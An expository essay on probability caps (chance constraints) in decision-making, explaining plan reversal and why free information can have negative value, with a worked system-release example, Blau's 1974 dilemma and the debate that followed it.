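# Plan reversal and the negative value of information under probability caps

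## Probability caps, plans and the value of information

A chance constraint, or probability cap, is a rule that the probability of a specified bad outcome may not exceed a stated level. The decision-maker looks for the most rewarding course of action that stays within the cap. Engineers use such rules where randomness makes it impossible to guarantee safety. The rules also suit other decisions where people want to go ahead only if the chance of disaster is below some percentage, such as whether to release a new AI system.

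Caps of this kind can have two odd effects when evidence may arrive between making a plan and carrying it out. A plan that met the cap on the first day may break it later, even if the plan provided for everything that has happened. Free evidence can also leave the decision-maker worse off by the measure they set out to maximise. Explaining either effect takes a few definitions and a little probability theory.

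### Origin and form of the problem

Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, introduced the method as a tool for "temporal planning under uncertainty", so it dealt with decisions spread over time from the beginning. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972) that Standard Oil of New Jersey needed a schedule for making, storing and distributing heating oil, for which demand depended on the weather. The first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game, and so planned for a hostile adversary that could foresee the company's every move, which weather is not. The company also had a policy of meeting all demand, but demand in a severe cold spell could exceed the most it could supply, and this had already happened several times. The planners needed a way to express a policy that holds almost all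 the time. Their solution, described by Charnes and Cooper (1963) in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits".

In symbols, the decision-maker chooses a policy π so as to

maximise E(benefit | π) subject to P(harm | π) ≤ α,

where E stands for the expected value, P for probability and α for the cap. (Charnes and Cooper wrote the constraint the other way up, as a minimum probability that things go right. A cap of 5% on harm is the same as a floor of 95% on its absence.) The expected benefit is the objective. In the basic model it gives no credit for risk reduced below the cap: of two policies with the same expected benefit, one with a risk of 4.9% and one with no risk at all, neither counts as better. Harm matters through the constraint or not at all.

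A policy is a complete plan, with an action for every piece of evidence that might turn up. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a sequence of functions, one for each time step, that take the whole history so far and return an action or a set of probabilities over actions. "Test on Thursday, and release on Friday if the test finds nothing" is a policy, and so is "Release on Friday", which ignores the evidence. This sense is wider than the everyday one, and much of what follows depends on it.

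It also matters what "harm" covers. Schmid and colleagues use a joint chance constraint, which caps the probability that a system ever leaves its safe region during a run. Other engineers cap the probability separately at each step, so many small permitted risks can add up. In the simplest cases, where harm can occur at only one step, the two caps are equivalent.

### The release example

A developer has built a system that is faulty with probability 5%. A faulty system is certain to cause harm if the developer releases it, and a sound one never does. Releasing the system yields a benefit of 100 whether or not harm follows, and withholding it yields 0. The cap on the probability of harm is 5%.

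Without further evidence, releasing carries a risk of exactly 5%, which the cap allows, so the developer releases and the objective is 100.

The example is artificial in two respects. The risk is exactly at the cap, which keeps the arithmetic short and the effects easy to see. And a release that hurts people scores just as high as one that does not, because the basic model leaves harm out of the score. Few real developers would describe their aims that way, but the heating-oil planners did something similar when they limited the probability of shortages and left shortages out of the cost to be minimised. Anyone who adopts a bare cap also leaves harm out of the objective.

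A perfect test always distinguishes a faulty system from a sound one, but an imperfect test might flag 80% of faulty systems and mistakenly flag 10% of sound ones. If a system has a 5% chance of being faulty, the imperfect test has a 13.5% chance of flagging it, made up of 4 percentage points from faulty systems and 9.5 from sound ones. A flag raises the chance of a fault to 4/13.5, or about 30%, and a pass lowers it to 1/86.5, or a little over 1%.

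### What evidence is worth

Decision theorists put a number on evidence by asking how much better the decision-maker can expect to do by learning first and acting afterwards. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning every unknown exactly. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from a particular study or test that teaches something short of everything. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, give the standard formulas. Write V(a, θ) for the net benefit of action a when the unknown facts are θ, and Z for the result of the study. Then

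EVPI = E( max over a of V(a, θ) ) − max over a of E( V(a, θ) )

EVSI = E( max over a of E( V(a, θ) | Z ) ) − max over a of E( V(a, θ) ).

In both lines, the second term is what the decision-maker can get by acting now. The first term is what they can get by choosing an action after seeing the evidence, averaged over what the evidence might be. The calculation is made before anyone has seen the evidence.

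Both tests have positive value if a penalty of 1,000 for harm replaces the cap. Releasing untested is then worth 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. With the perfect test, the developer releases only sound systems and expects 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the EVPI is 45. With the imperfect test, the best policy is to release after a pass and withhold after a flag, which is worth 0.865 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 76.5, so the EVSI is 26.5. Jackson and colleagues write that information has value only if it changes the decision, and here both tests stop some releases that would have gone ahead without them.

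In ordinary problems of this kind, neither the EVSI nor the EVPI can be negative, because the decision-maker can ignore the result and act as before. The EVSI also cannot exceed the EVPI, because no study can provide more than perfect information. So 0 ≤ EVSI ≤ EVPI, and planners treat the EVPI as a ceiling. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) describes it as an upper bound on the value of a survey designed to reveal the outcomes in advance. It was a surprise when Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example under a probability cap where the inequalities were reversed, with 0 > EVSI > EVPI.

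The argument for the ordinary ordering assumes that, after the result comes in, the decision-maker may still act as before. A cap can make this assumption false, depending on when the decision-maker checks the cap.

### One cap, checked once or checked again

The formula P(harm | π) ≤ α doesn't specify what the decision-maker knows when computing the probability. An initial cap is checked once, at the start, and limits the policy's risk averaged over all the evidence that might arrive. A re-applied cap is checked again at each stage, with the same α, and limits the risk given the evidence available at that stage.

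The distinction was known before the puzzles it causes. Charnes and colleagues describe a two-stage model in which the decision-maker observes some random quantities before making the second decision. They note that the probability in the constraints can be read either as a total probability or as a probability conditional on what the decision-maker has observed by the second stage, and that the two readings give different models. They leave the choice to the modeller.

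The re-applied cap is the stricter of the two, and the proof is short. Suppose the evidence takes one of several values e, with probabilities P(e) that sum to 1. Under a given policy, let r(e) be the probability of harm given e. The law of total probability says that the overall risk is the average of these conditional risks, each weighted by the chance of the evidence:

P(harm) = Σ P(e) · r(e).

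If the policy meets the re-applied cap, every r(e) is at most α. P(harm) is an average of the r(e) values, so it is also at most α, and the policy meets the initial cap. The same argument works for several stages if e is the whole history of evidence up to any chosen stage.

The converse fails, as the release example shows. One possible policy is to run the perfect test and then release regardless of the result. The test finds a fault with probability 5%, in which case release is certain to cause harm; otherwise release is harmless. The average risk is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 5%, so the policy meets the initial cap. But if the test finds a fault, the risk rises to 100%, twenty times the re-applied cap.

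The gap can be this wide because an initial cap limits only the product P(e) · r(e). A result with probability α or less can carry any conditional risk, up to certainty, as long as the policy runs little enough risk elsewhere. An imperfect test can also open the gap. Under "release whatever the test shows", the imperfect test leaves a risk of 30% after a flag and about 1% after a pass, and these again average to 5%. They must, because for a fixed policy the expected change in estimated risk is zero. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, base their method for controlling systems under random disturbance on this property, observing that the remaining probability of safety is conserved in expectation. So if a developer starts exactly at the cap, any test with some bearing on whether the system is faulty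 has at least one possible result after which release breaks the re-applied cap.

Intuition favours the second check. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene, 2025) criticises control methods whose guarantees hold only relative to the state measured at the start. If a driver set out with a low probability of a puncture and now has one, the earlier probability is no help, and the tyre needs fixing. The same reasoning is hard to reject when the alternative is knowingly releasing a faulty system because the plan had "already counted" that case.

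However, a developer who releases without testing causes harm in one case out of twenty, and so does a developer who tests and releases whatever the result. Because the frequency of harm is the same, it cannot justify a cap that allows the first and forbids the second. The justification has to be a view about acting despite known danger, or about the duty to use what one knows. Such a view may well be correct, but it is not part of the rule "keep the probability of harm below 5%".

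The re-applied cap can also become impossible to satisfy. Fiacchini and colleagues study systems subject to disturbances of unlimited size, which can push the system so far outside its safe region that no available action meets the constraint. When that happens, they loosen the constraint by as little as possible. This problem cannot arise in the release example, because withholding is always available and carries no risk.

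### Following a plan and reversing it

Changing course after bad news is often part of the plan. Suppose the developer adopts the policy "run the perfect test, release if it finds nothing, withhold if it finds a fault", and the test finds a fault. The developer's estimate of the risk from release rises from 5% to 100%, and the developer withholds a release that looked likely before the test. This is not a plan reversal, because the policy already specified withholding after this result.

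Time inconsistency, by contrast, occurs when a policy that was optimal at the start is no longer optimal, or no longer permitted, when the same problem is solved again at a later point that the policy had foreseen. For a developer who plans under the initial cap, the best policy is to release after every result, because this meets the cap and earns the full 100, while withholding after any result would lose some benefit. If the test then finds a fault and the developer re-applies the 5% cap, release is no longer permitted and the developer cannot follow the plan. The evidence and the change in belief are the same as in the previous paragraph, but here the plan had specified release after this result.

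Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, show how easy it is to confuse the two. They consider a manager who controls a stock of goods and works out on Monday how much to use on each following day. On Tuesday an unforeseen disturbance has left the stock higher or lower than predicted, and a fresh calculation gives a different amount from Monday's. The manager seems inconsistent only because Monday's plan fixed the amounts in advance. If the manager had instead worked out a rule giving the best action for each possible level of stock, Tuesday's calculation would have confirmed it. Under standard conditions, such a rule always exists in problems without a cap, and it remains optimal from every later position.

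The guarantee fails when Carpentier and colleagues add a limit on the probability of a bad final state and keep it at the same level each time the manager re-solves the problem. Without a cap, the best action after a flag depends only on what can happen after a flag. With an initial cap, all the branches share one allowance of risk, so any risk the developer takes after a flag reduces what he or she can take after a pass. The right action on one branch therefore depends on what the policy does on branches that never came about, and a new calculation that looks only forward leaves those branches out. In 1996, the operations researcher Moshe Haviv had already given a well-known example of such a reversal in a constrained Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the decision-maker maximises one total while keeping another within a limit.

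Whether a policy is consistent thus depends on the problems that the decision-maker poses later. The definition in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) reflects this by testing a policy against a family of later problems, indexed by the state reached and, where there is a constraint, by its level. One way to pose the later problem is to restate the limit at its original level, a choice that the 2010 paper itself calls naive and open to question.

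This suggests that both effects come from the gap between the initial cap and the re-applied cap. A developer who plans under the first and must later obey the second will sometimes have to abandon the plan. Planning under the re-applied cap from the outset prevents that, but it can give a free test negative value, because after some results the cap forbids a release that it would have allowed without the test. If this is right, neither effect should occur for a developer who checks the cap once and then carries out the policy whatever the evidence shows.

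## Why information can have negative value under a cap

Blau found his reversed inequalities in the basic chance-constrained model of stochastic linear programming. In this model, a planner maximises a linear objective subject to linear constraints that contain random quantities and must hold with at least a stated probability. Blau called the result an "apparent dilemma" and suggested a way to resolve it. In their reply, Charnes and Cooper (1975) split the dilemma into two parts: perfect information is worth less than a sample, and both have negative value. The release example reproduces both parts if the developer has to reapply the cap after testing.

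### The release example with a re-applied cap

Without a test, the developer releases at a risk of exactly 5%, as before, and the objective is 100.

Now suppose a free test catches half of faulty systems and never flags a sound one. It flags a system with probability 2.5%, and every flagged system is faulty, so the cap rules out release after a flag. After a pass, the probability of a fault is 2.5/97.5, or about 2.6%, and the developer may still release. The developer therefore releases with probability 97.5%, and the objective falls to 97.5. With a perfect test, the developer withholds every faulty system and the objective falls to 95.

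| Evidence before the decision | Objective | Probability of harm | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5% | – |
| Test that catches half of faulty systems | 97.5 | 2.5% | −2.5 (EVSI) |
| Perfect test | 95 | 0% | −5 (EVPI) |

This is Blau's ordering, 0 > EVSI > EVPI. A developer who cared only about the objective would turn down both tests and pay up to 5 to avoid the perfect one.

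Each test lowers the developer's score but also lowers the probability of harm, and the objective gives no credit for that reduction once the risk is within the cap. In both cases, the developer gives up one release, worth 100, for each harm avoided. Anyone who thinks a harm is worse than the loss of 100 would rank the three rows in the opposite order, which is why one family of remedies replaces the cap with a penalty on risk. The negative values measure the change in the developer's score, so they are not evidence that testing makes the world worse.

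Which of the two negative values is lower depends on the test. The imperfect test described earlier flags 13.5% of systems, most of them sound. A flag raises the risk well above the cap, so the developer withholds every flagged system and the objective falls to 86.5. The EVSI is −13.5, lower than the EVPI of −5, because false alarms make the developer withhold sound systems that it could have released with a perfect test. The usual inequalities can therefore fail with 0 > EVPI > EVSI as well as with Blau's ordering.

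Weak tests can be much worse than this. Suppose a test certifies one system in a hundred as sound and gives no result for the others. The probability of a fault in each uncertified system rises from 5% to 5/99, or 5.05%, which is over the cap, so the developer has to withhold all of them. Although the test hardly changes anyone's beliefs, it lowers the objective from 100 to 1.

Such a collapse requires a starting risk very close to the cap. Suppose the starting risk is p, no higher than α, and a test pushes the risk above α with probability q. The risks after the test must average to p, so q must be less than p/α. If the starting risk is 1% and the cap is 5%, a test can block less than a fifth of releases, while a perfect test would block 1% of them. A margin below the cap therefore protects the developer, but an imperfect test can still block up to 1/α times as many releases as a perfect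 one.

### The step that fails in the usual proof

The argument that free information cannot hurt someone who maximises expected utility is short. I. J. Good gave its best-known version in 1967, and David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments, from the early 1950s, covers similar ground. Let a\* be the best action without the test. After any result z, the decision-maker picks the best action in the light of z, and this is at least as good as a\*:

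max over a of E( V(a, θ) | z ) ≥ E( V(a\*, θ) | z ).

Averaging both sides over the possible results turns the right-hand side into E( V(a\*, θ) ), the value the decision-maker expects from acting at once. The left-hand side becomes the value they expect from testing first. So testing first is at least as good, and the EVSI cannot be negative. The same proof covers the EVPI, since a perfect test is one kind of test.

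The inequality holds only if a\* is still available after every z. Under a re-applied cap, the set of available actions depends on z. In the release example, a\* is "release", but after a flag the only permitted action is "withhold". The left-hand side is then 0 and the right-hand side is 100. A pass adds no gain to offset this loss, because the developer would have released those systems anyway. The proof assumes that the developer can ignore the result, and the cap forbids this after a flag.

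The other inequality, EVSI ≤ EVPI, fails for a similar reason. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) describes Blackwell's comparison, in which one source of information is more informative than another if every decision-maker weakly prefers it, whatever their options and tastes. Perfect information ranks highest because anyone who has it can imitate a weaker test by discarding some of it. A developer with a perfect test could imitate the test that catches half of faulty systems by tossing a coin whenever the perfect test finds a fault, withholding the system on heads and releasing it on tails. That would restore the objective to 97.5. But on tails the developer would knowingly release a faulty system, which the re-applied cap forbids.

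### A convex curve and a step

The geometric form of this failure also gives the sign of the EVPI at every level of risk. Let v(p) be the highest expected value the decision-maker can get by acting now, when the probability of a fault is p.

The developer who has no cap counts each harm as a loss of 1,000, so releasing is worth 100 − 1,000p. Withholding is worth 0, and v(p) is the larger of the two values. Its graph falls in a straight line from 100 at p = 0 to zero at p = 10%, then stays flat. This curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. The convexity arises because expected utility is linear in the probabilities for any fixed action, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always convex. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, uses convexity to prove that information never has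 negative value.

A test replaces the current p with one of several new values that average to p. The expected value after a perfect test is therefore the height, at p, of the straight line from v(0) to v(1). For the developer who counts harm as a loss of 1,000, that line runs from 100 down to 0, and its height at p = 5% is 95. The curve's height there is 50, so the gap is 45, the EVPI calculated earlier for this developer. Because the line never passes below a convex curve, the gap is never negative.

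Under the re-applied cap, the best value is

v(p) = 100 if p ≤ α, and v(p) = 0 if p > α.

The two actions still have straight lines, at heights 100 and 0, but the line for release stops at α. The upper edge therefore drops from 100 to 0 at α, so it is not convex. No utility function could produce this edge, because maximizing expected utility always produces a convex curve.

A perfect test leads to release whenever the system is sound, so its expected value is 100(1 − p) at every p. Subtracting v(p) gives

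EVPI = −100p if p ≤ α,

EVPI = 100(1 − p) if p > α.

With a cap of 5%, the perfect test is worth −5 to a developer whose system has a 5% chance of being faulty, and +94.9 to one whose system has a 5.1% chance. Their risks differ by a tenth of a percentage point, but the first developer would pay to avoid the test and the second would pay almost the whole value of the release to get it. Information under a cap can therefore be very valuable, but its value is negative for those who could have gone ahead without it.

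The signs are the same for imperfect tests in this example. Below the cap no test has positive value, because the developer is already releasing and a result can only stop a release. Above the cap no test has negative value, because the developer is already withholding and a result can only permit one. (Above the cap, a deliberately coarse test can be worth more than a perfect one, which gives developers a bad incentive.)

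De Lara and Gossner define a "confidence set" as the beliefs at which every action that is optimal now would still be optimal. Under expected utility, information has positive value exactly when it might move the decision-maker's belief out of that set. For the developer who counts harm as a loss of 1,000, the set runs from p = 0 to p = 10%, and a result above 10% helps by preventing a bad release. For a developer with a 5% cap and a starting risk below it, release remains the best permitted action from p = 0 to p = 5%. A result above 5% also stops a release, but under this developer's objective that is purely a loss.

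A good fallback makes the loss smaller. Suppose the developer could release a restricted version that is harmless even if faulty and worth 60. After finding a fault, the developer would then get 60 instead of 0, and the EVPI at p = 5% would rise from −5 to −2. In richer problems, the evidence may also help the developer estimate the size of the benefit, and the usual gain from a better-informed choice may then outweigh the loss from the cap. The rule about signs is therefore specific to the two-action example, though information can have negative value in other problems too.

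### Perfect information turns a cap into a ban

For p ≤ α, the EVPI is −100p, which does not depend on α. After a perfect test, the probability of harm from a release is either 0 or 1, so re-applied caps of 5% and 50% permit release in exactly the same cases. The cap allowed some risk of harm before the test, but afterwards it permits only releases that are certain to be harmless.

Climate economists have encountered this problem with temperature targets. *Operationalizing climate targets under learning* (Neubersch, Held and Otto, 2014) discusses the method of finding the cheapest policy that keeps global warming below a chosen limit. Nobody can guarantee staying below the limit, because scientists are unsure how strongly the climate responds to emissions, so the target needs a probability. The paper uses a target of 2 °C with at least a 66% chance of success, which caps the chance of overshooting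 at 34%.

Suppose researchers learn exactly how sensitive the climate is. Any given emissions path is then certain either to overshoot the target or to meet it. The 34% allowance disappears, and the planner has to meet the target even if the climate turns out to be very sensitive, which is expensive and in some cases impossible. Neubersch and colleagues note that part of the literature avoids this problem by cutting off the upper tail of the distribution of climate sensitivity, which excludes those cases by assumption.

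They credit Blau with first pointing out that expected learning can have negative value under such a rule, and add that a planner would decline to learn if given the choice. They find this "normatively unappealing". It is also a practical problem, because governments and research bodies want to know how much to spend on climate observation, and they cannot work that out with a method that gives better observations a negative value. *Cost-Risk Analysis Reconsidered* (2023) still lists negative information values and infeasible targets as the problems to overcome.

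The infeasible cases make the climate problem harsher than the release example, where withholding is always possible. But information can have negative value even without them. A planner who could meet the target in every case, at a high enough cost, might still prefer not to learn which case is true.

### When the developer checks the cap only once

If the developer applies the cap only at the start, the usual proof works again. A policy that ignores the test result has the same overall risk as acting without the test, so it meets the initial cap whenever acting without the test does. The developer can then always fall back on that policy, so neither EVSI nor EVPI can be negative. EVSI ≤ EVPI also holds again as long as policies may include coin tosses, because the developer can use a perfect test to imitate a weak one.

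In the release example, the best policy under the initial cap is to release regardless of what the perfect test shows, so the objective stays at 100 and the EVPI is zero. This confirms the prediction that the negative value comes from re-applying the cap. The drawback is that this policy releases systems known to be faulty.

This also happens when the starting risk does not equal the cap. Suppose the probability of a fault is 10% and the initial cap is still 5%. Without a test, the developer can toss a coin and release on heads, which gives an objective of 50 and a risk of 5%. With a perfect test, the best policy is to release every sound system and toss a coin for each faulty one, which releases half of them and raises the objective to 95. The test is worth 45, so the developer welcomes it, and then uses part of what it reveals to choose which known faults to release. Keeping risk below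 the cap has no benefit in this model, so the best policy uses the full allowance, and after a perfect test it can do so only by releasing systems that will certainly cause harm.

Neither version of the cap gives a positive value to a free test that prevents harm at a modest cost, though most people would want it to. The re-applied cap makes the developer act on the result but counts doing so as a loss. The initial cap removes that loss, but also the developer's reason to act on bad news. Re-applying the cap makes the test's value negative, but changing when the cap is checked cannot make the value positive, because the objective leaves out harm.

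### Information aversion outside expected utility

Caps are one of several kinds of rule under which a person may prefer not to know. Wakker (1988) argued in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that anyone who violates the independence condition will be averse to information in some choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this condition to characterise expected utility. It requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another keep that preference when each is mixed, in the same proportions, with the same third gamble.

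A probability cap does violate it. With a cap of 5%, a developer prefers releasing a system with a 5% risk to withholding it. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the developer gets its original option or a third gamble, the release of a different system with an 8% risk. If the original option is release, the total risk is half of 5% plus half of 8%, or 6.5%, which is over the cap. If the original option is withholding, the total risk is 4%, which is allowed. The developer's preference has reversed because of a release that would happen only if the coin fell the other way.

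This matters for information because a person who learns a result before choosing chooses for one branch at a time. Under independence, the best choice on a branch doesn't depend on what would have happened on the others, so the separate choices add up to the best overall plan. Without independence, they can add up to a plan that the person would have ranked in advance below acting with no information. In the release example, the choices made after each result of a perfect test add up to 95, while acting without the test gives 100. Wakker's claim concerns only some choices, which fits the way the sign of the EVPI varies. Under the same cap, a developer at 5% avoids the test and a developer at 6% seeks it.

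Wakker meant his result as a defence of independence, but it is a good defence only for someone who accepts how he sets up the problem. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, called the defence ingenious but noted that it addresses a particular formal set-up, in which gambles are probability distributions over prizes. Sobel took a mixture of two gambles in this set-up to be the gamble one gets by multiplying out the probabilities. By that standard, "release untested" and "run the perfect test, then release whatever it shows" are the same gamble, since both lead to harm with probability 5%. Someone who thinks it is worse to release a system after finding the fault will not accept this, and for them the re-applied cap may reflect something real about responsibility that a distribution over prizes leaves out.

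Even where independence fails, perfect information often keeps its value. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, credits Edward Schlee with showing that perfect information cannot have negative value if preferences satisfy a weak dominance condition. Roughly, the condition is that one policy must be at least as good as another overall if its outcome is at least as good whatever the facts turn out to be. The re-applied cap gives a negative EVPI, so something like this condition must fail. It fails for the choice between "release untested" and "release only if the system is sound". If the system is sound, the two policies have the same outcome. If it is faulty, releasing means certain harm, which a 5% cap forbids, so withholding is better by the cap's own standard. Releasing only sound systems is therefore at least as good in both cases, but the objective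 scores it at 95 and untested release at 100.

I think this is a more serious objection to the capped model than the violation of independence, which many people are willing to accept. It is hard to see how someone could want a result in every possible case and yet not want it overall. The best reply is that the cap may be a rule a regulator imposed on a developer who cares only about the benefit, and need not describe what anyone wants. The charge of incoherence then no longer applies, though the developer still has a reason to avoid the test.

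Iskandar studies decisions in which the evidence is consistent with more than one probability distribution, for example because two defensible reviews of the same research disagree. A cautious rule is to calculate each policy's expected benefit under every such distribution and choose the policy whose lowest expected benefit is highest. Iskandar proves that information cannot have negative value under this rule if the decision-maker may adopt policies that ignore it, and gives an example in which its value is −1/2 when such policies are not allowed.

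In that example, the decision-maker sees a signal, and both the signal and a hidden fact are either 0 or 1. One action always pays nothing, and the other is a bet that pays 1 if the signal and the fact match and loses 1 if they differ. The probabilities have two extreme cases, one where the signal and the fact always match and one where they never do. In both, the signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without the signal, the cautious choice is the action that pays nothing. If the decision-maker must respond to the signal by betting after one value and declining after the other, they bet half the time. In the worst case they lose every bet, for an expected loss of 1/2. If they may ignore the signal, they decline every time and the value of the information returns to zero.

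Here Iskandar stipulates that the decision-maker must respond to the result. A re-applied cap creates a similar restriction without that stipulation, although it doesn't exclude every policy that ignores the result. "Always withhold" still meets the cap, but it is worth nothing, so it doesn't prevent the test from having negative value. Iskandar's proof relies on every action available before the signal remaining available afterwards with the same guaranteed value. The capped developer loses the one action that made acting without a test attractive.

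The restriction can also arise under imprecise probabilities without any stipulation, if the decision-maker applies the cautious rule afresh after the signal. Keep the same two possibilities and offer a different bet, which pays 2 if the hidden fact is 1 and costs 1 if it is 0. Beforehand, both possibilities give the hidden fact an even chance of being 1, so the bet has an expected value of 1/2 and the decision-maker would accept it. After the signal, the hidden fact is certainly 1 under one possibility and certainly 0 under the other, whichever value the signal took. The worst case is now a certain loss of 1, so the decision-maker declines and gets nothing. The free signal has lowered the guaranteed value from 1/2 to 0. Statisticians call this widening of the probabilities "dilation", and Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld discussed the aversion to free information that can result in a 2008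 paper, *Is Ignorance Bliss?*

As with the cap, the plan "accept whatever the signal is" looks good in advance, but the decision-maker, following their own rule, rejects it at the next stage. Iskandar describes the theorem as a one-decision counterpart of a sequential effect that the philosophers Bradley and Steele identified, in which free information is bad for a cautious agent who cannot ignore it. In Iskandar's setting, deciding which medical research to fund, the analyst can always choose not to act on inconclusive evidence, so the value of information is never negative. A developer under a re-applied cap cannot ignore a weak test that moves the risk from 5% to 5.05%.

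## The dispute over Blau's example, 1974 to 1987

Blau published his example in *Management Science*, and by 1987 the journal had published eight more papers and notes on the dispute. Their authors disagreed about whether the fault lay in the example, in chance constraints as a way of modelling decisions, or in the comparison with Bayesian decision analysis. A Bayesian puts probabilities on unknown facts, updates them on the evidence and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

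### The example or the method

Besides suggesting a resolution, Blau drew wider conclusions from the dilemma, which Charnes and Cooper discussed in their 1975 reply, *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. By their account, he raised philosophical objections and connected them with the contrast between Bayesian decision theory and more classical statistics. They complained that he had only sketched the connection. Classical hypothesis testing does resemble planning under an initial cap, because it usually limits the chance of a false alarm before the data arrive. The statistician sets this limit, often at 5%, and then looks for the test most likely to detect a real effect within it.

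*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (Hogan, Morris and Thompson, 1981) extended the criticism from Blau's example to the whole method. It compared chance constraints with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner can correct a shortfall after it occurs and counts the cost of doing so. In the heating-oil problem, a chance constraint only limits how often the company runs short. A recourse model would let the company buy emergency supplies in a cold spell and would include their price in the cost to be minimised.

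The two methods can lead to the same decision. Suppose oil costs 1 a unit in summer and 20 a unit in a winter emergency, and leftover oil is worthless. Storing one more unit costs 1 for certain and saves 20 if demand exceeds the current stock, so the company should keep adding oil until the chance of a shortage falls to 1/20, or 5%. A planner who ignores emergency prices and buys the cheapest stock that keeps the chance of a shortage within 5% buys the same amount. *Chance-Constrained Equivalents of Some Stochastic Programming Problems* established such equivalences in 1968, before Blau, for several problems in which a planner minimises an expected loss.

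But the match depends on the prices. If the summer price doubles, the recourse planner accepts a 10% chance of a shortage, while the capped planner still insists on 5%. To set the right cap, the company would need to know the emergency price, and if it knew that, it could use the recourse model instead. Hogan and colleagues built on Garstka's distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence to argue that much of the practical usefulness of recourse models is lost in the move to chance constraints. They also found little evidence in published applications that people were using the method with the necessary care. They concluded that the method is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and of limited value for computation.

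Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”*, replied that their critics had contrived a very simple artificial example to indict all chance-constrained programming, and had analysed it wrongly. They said they were showing this "once again", which suggests that they thought Blau had made a similar mistake. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, said that the response addressed a tangential issue and did not affect their conclusions.

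The release example proves in a few lines of arithmetic that information can have negative value under a cap, so that result holds whether or not anyone made a mistake in 1974 or 1981. The charge that chance constraints are a bad method in general needs a broader argument, like the one about oil prices, because no single example can prove it. The best reply to that argument is that planners often have no emergency price to use. A company may be unable to put a figure on the harm of leaving customers without heat, but it can still plan by using a cap.

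### When a cap has an equivalent utility problem

The later papers address whether a utility function can reproduce the decisions of someone who obeys a probability cap. If it can, that person looks like an ordinary Bayesian, for whom free information never has negative value, and Blau's dilemma seems to disappear.

Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, took a Bayesian approach. Earlier models typically assumed that the planner knows the probability distribution of every random quantity. Jagannathan assumed that the planner knows the form of the distribution but not its parameters, and can observe a random sample before deciding. For example, the planner might know that demand follows a bell curve but not where the curve is centred. Jagannathan derived the EVSI and the expected net gain from sampling for recourse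 models, then obtained similar results for chance-constrained models.

Prompted by Blau's paper and the 1975 reply, Irving LaValle had already compared the best achievable values under different information structures in *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986). In *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987), he objected that Jagannathan had introduced a utility function and that the resulting problem was not equivalent to the capped one. Information did not have negative value in the utility problem, but this did not refute Blau's example, which concerned the capped problem.

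The release example can test this objection. If the available information is fixed, an equivalent utility problem does exist. The developer's system has a 10% chance of being faulty, and the initial cap is 5%. Without a test, the best policy is to toss a coin and release on heads, which gives an objective value of 50. If a penalty of 1,000 for each harm replaces the cap, releasing is worth 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 0, the same as withholding, so the coin toss is again among the best policies.

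The figure of 1,000 comes from the rate at which this developer can trade risk for benefit. Each extra percentage point of risk brings 10 more in benefit, or 1,000 per unit of probability. Mathematicians call this rate a Lagrange multiplier. In a problem with finitely many actions and results, one always exists if policies may include coin tosses and at least one policy has a risk strictly below the cap. In related work, *Expected Utility, Penalty Functions, and Duality in Stochastic Nonlinear Programming* (1986) applied expected utility to the random part of a constrained problem and obtained a penalty for violating the constraints on average.

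### The effect of new information

With a perfect test, the developer gets a benefit of 90 from releasing sound systems and can gain more only by releasing systems it knows are faulty. Each percentage point of risk then adds only 1 in benefit, so the penalty that reproduces the capped policy falls from 1,000 to 100. The table gives the score under each rule, after subtracting any penalty.

| Rule | Score without a test | Score with a perfect test | EVPI |
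|---|---|---|---|
| Initial cap of 5% | 50 | 95 | 45 |
| Penalty of 1,000 per harm | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Penalty of 100 per harm | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The penalty of 1,000 makes the capped policy optimal only without the test, and the penalty of 100 makes it optimal only with the test. The test is worth 90 under the first penalty and 0 under the second, but the capped developer values it at 45.

No other utility function would do better. An expected-utility maximiser will toss a coin only when indifferent between the two actions. The capped developer tosses a coin when it knows a system is faulty, so it would have to be indifferent between releasing a faulty system and withholding it. It also tosses a coin when it has no test, so it would have to be indifferent between releasing and withholding a system that might be faulty or sound. It would then have to be indifferent about sound systems too, but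 it releases every sound system and would lose benefit by doing anything else.

A re-applied cap more closely matches a fixed penalty for harm, and the way the match fails is more informative. Suppose a developer subtracts 2,000 for each harm. Releasing at risk p is then worth 100 − 2,000p, which is zero when the risk is exactly 5%. This developer can therefore release at any risk up to 5% and withhold above it, just as a developer under a re-applied cap would. The two would make the same choice after every possible test result, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by their releases.

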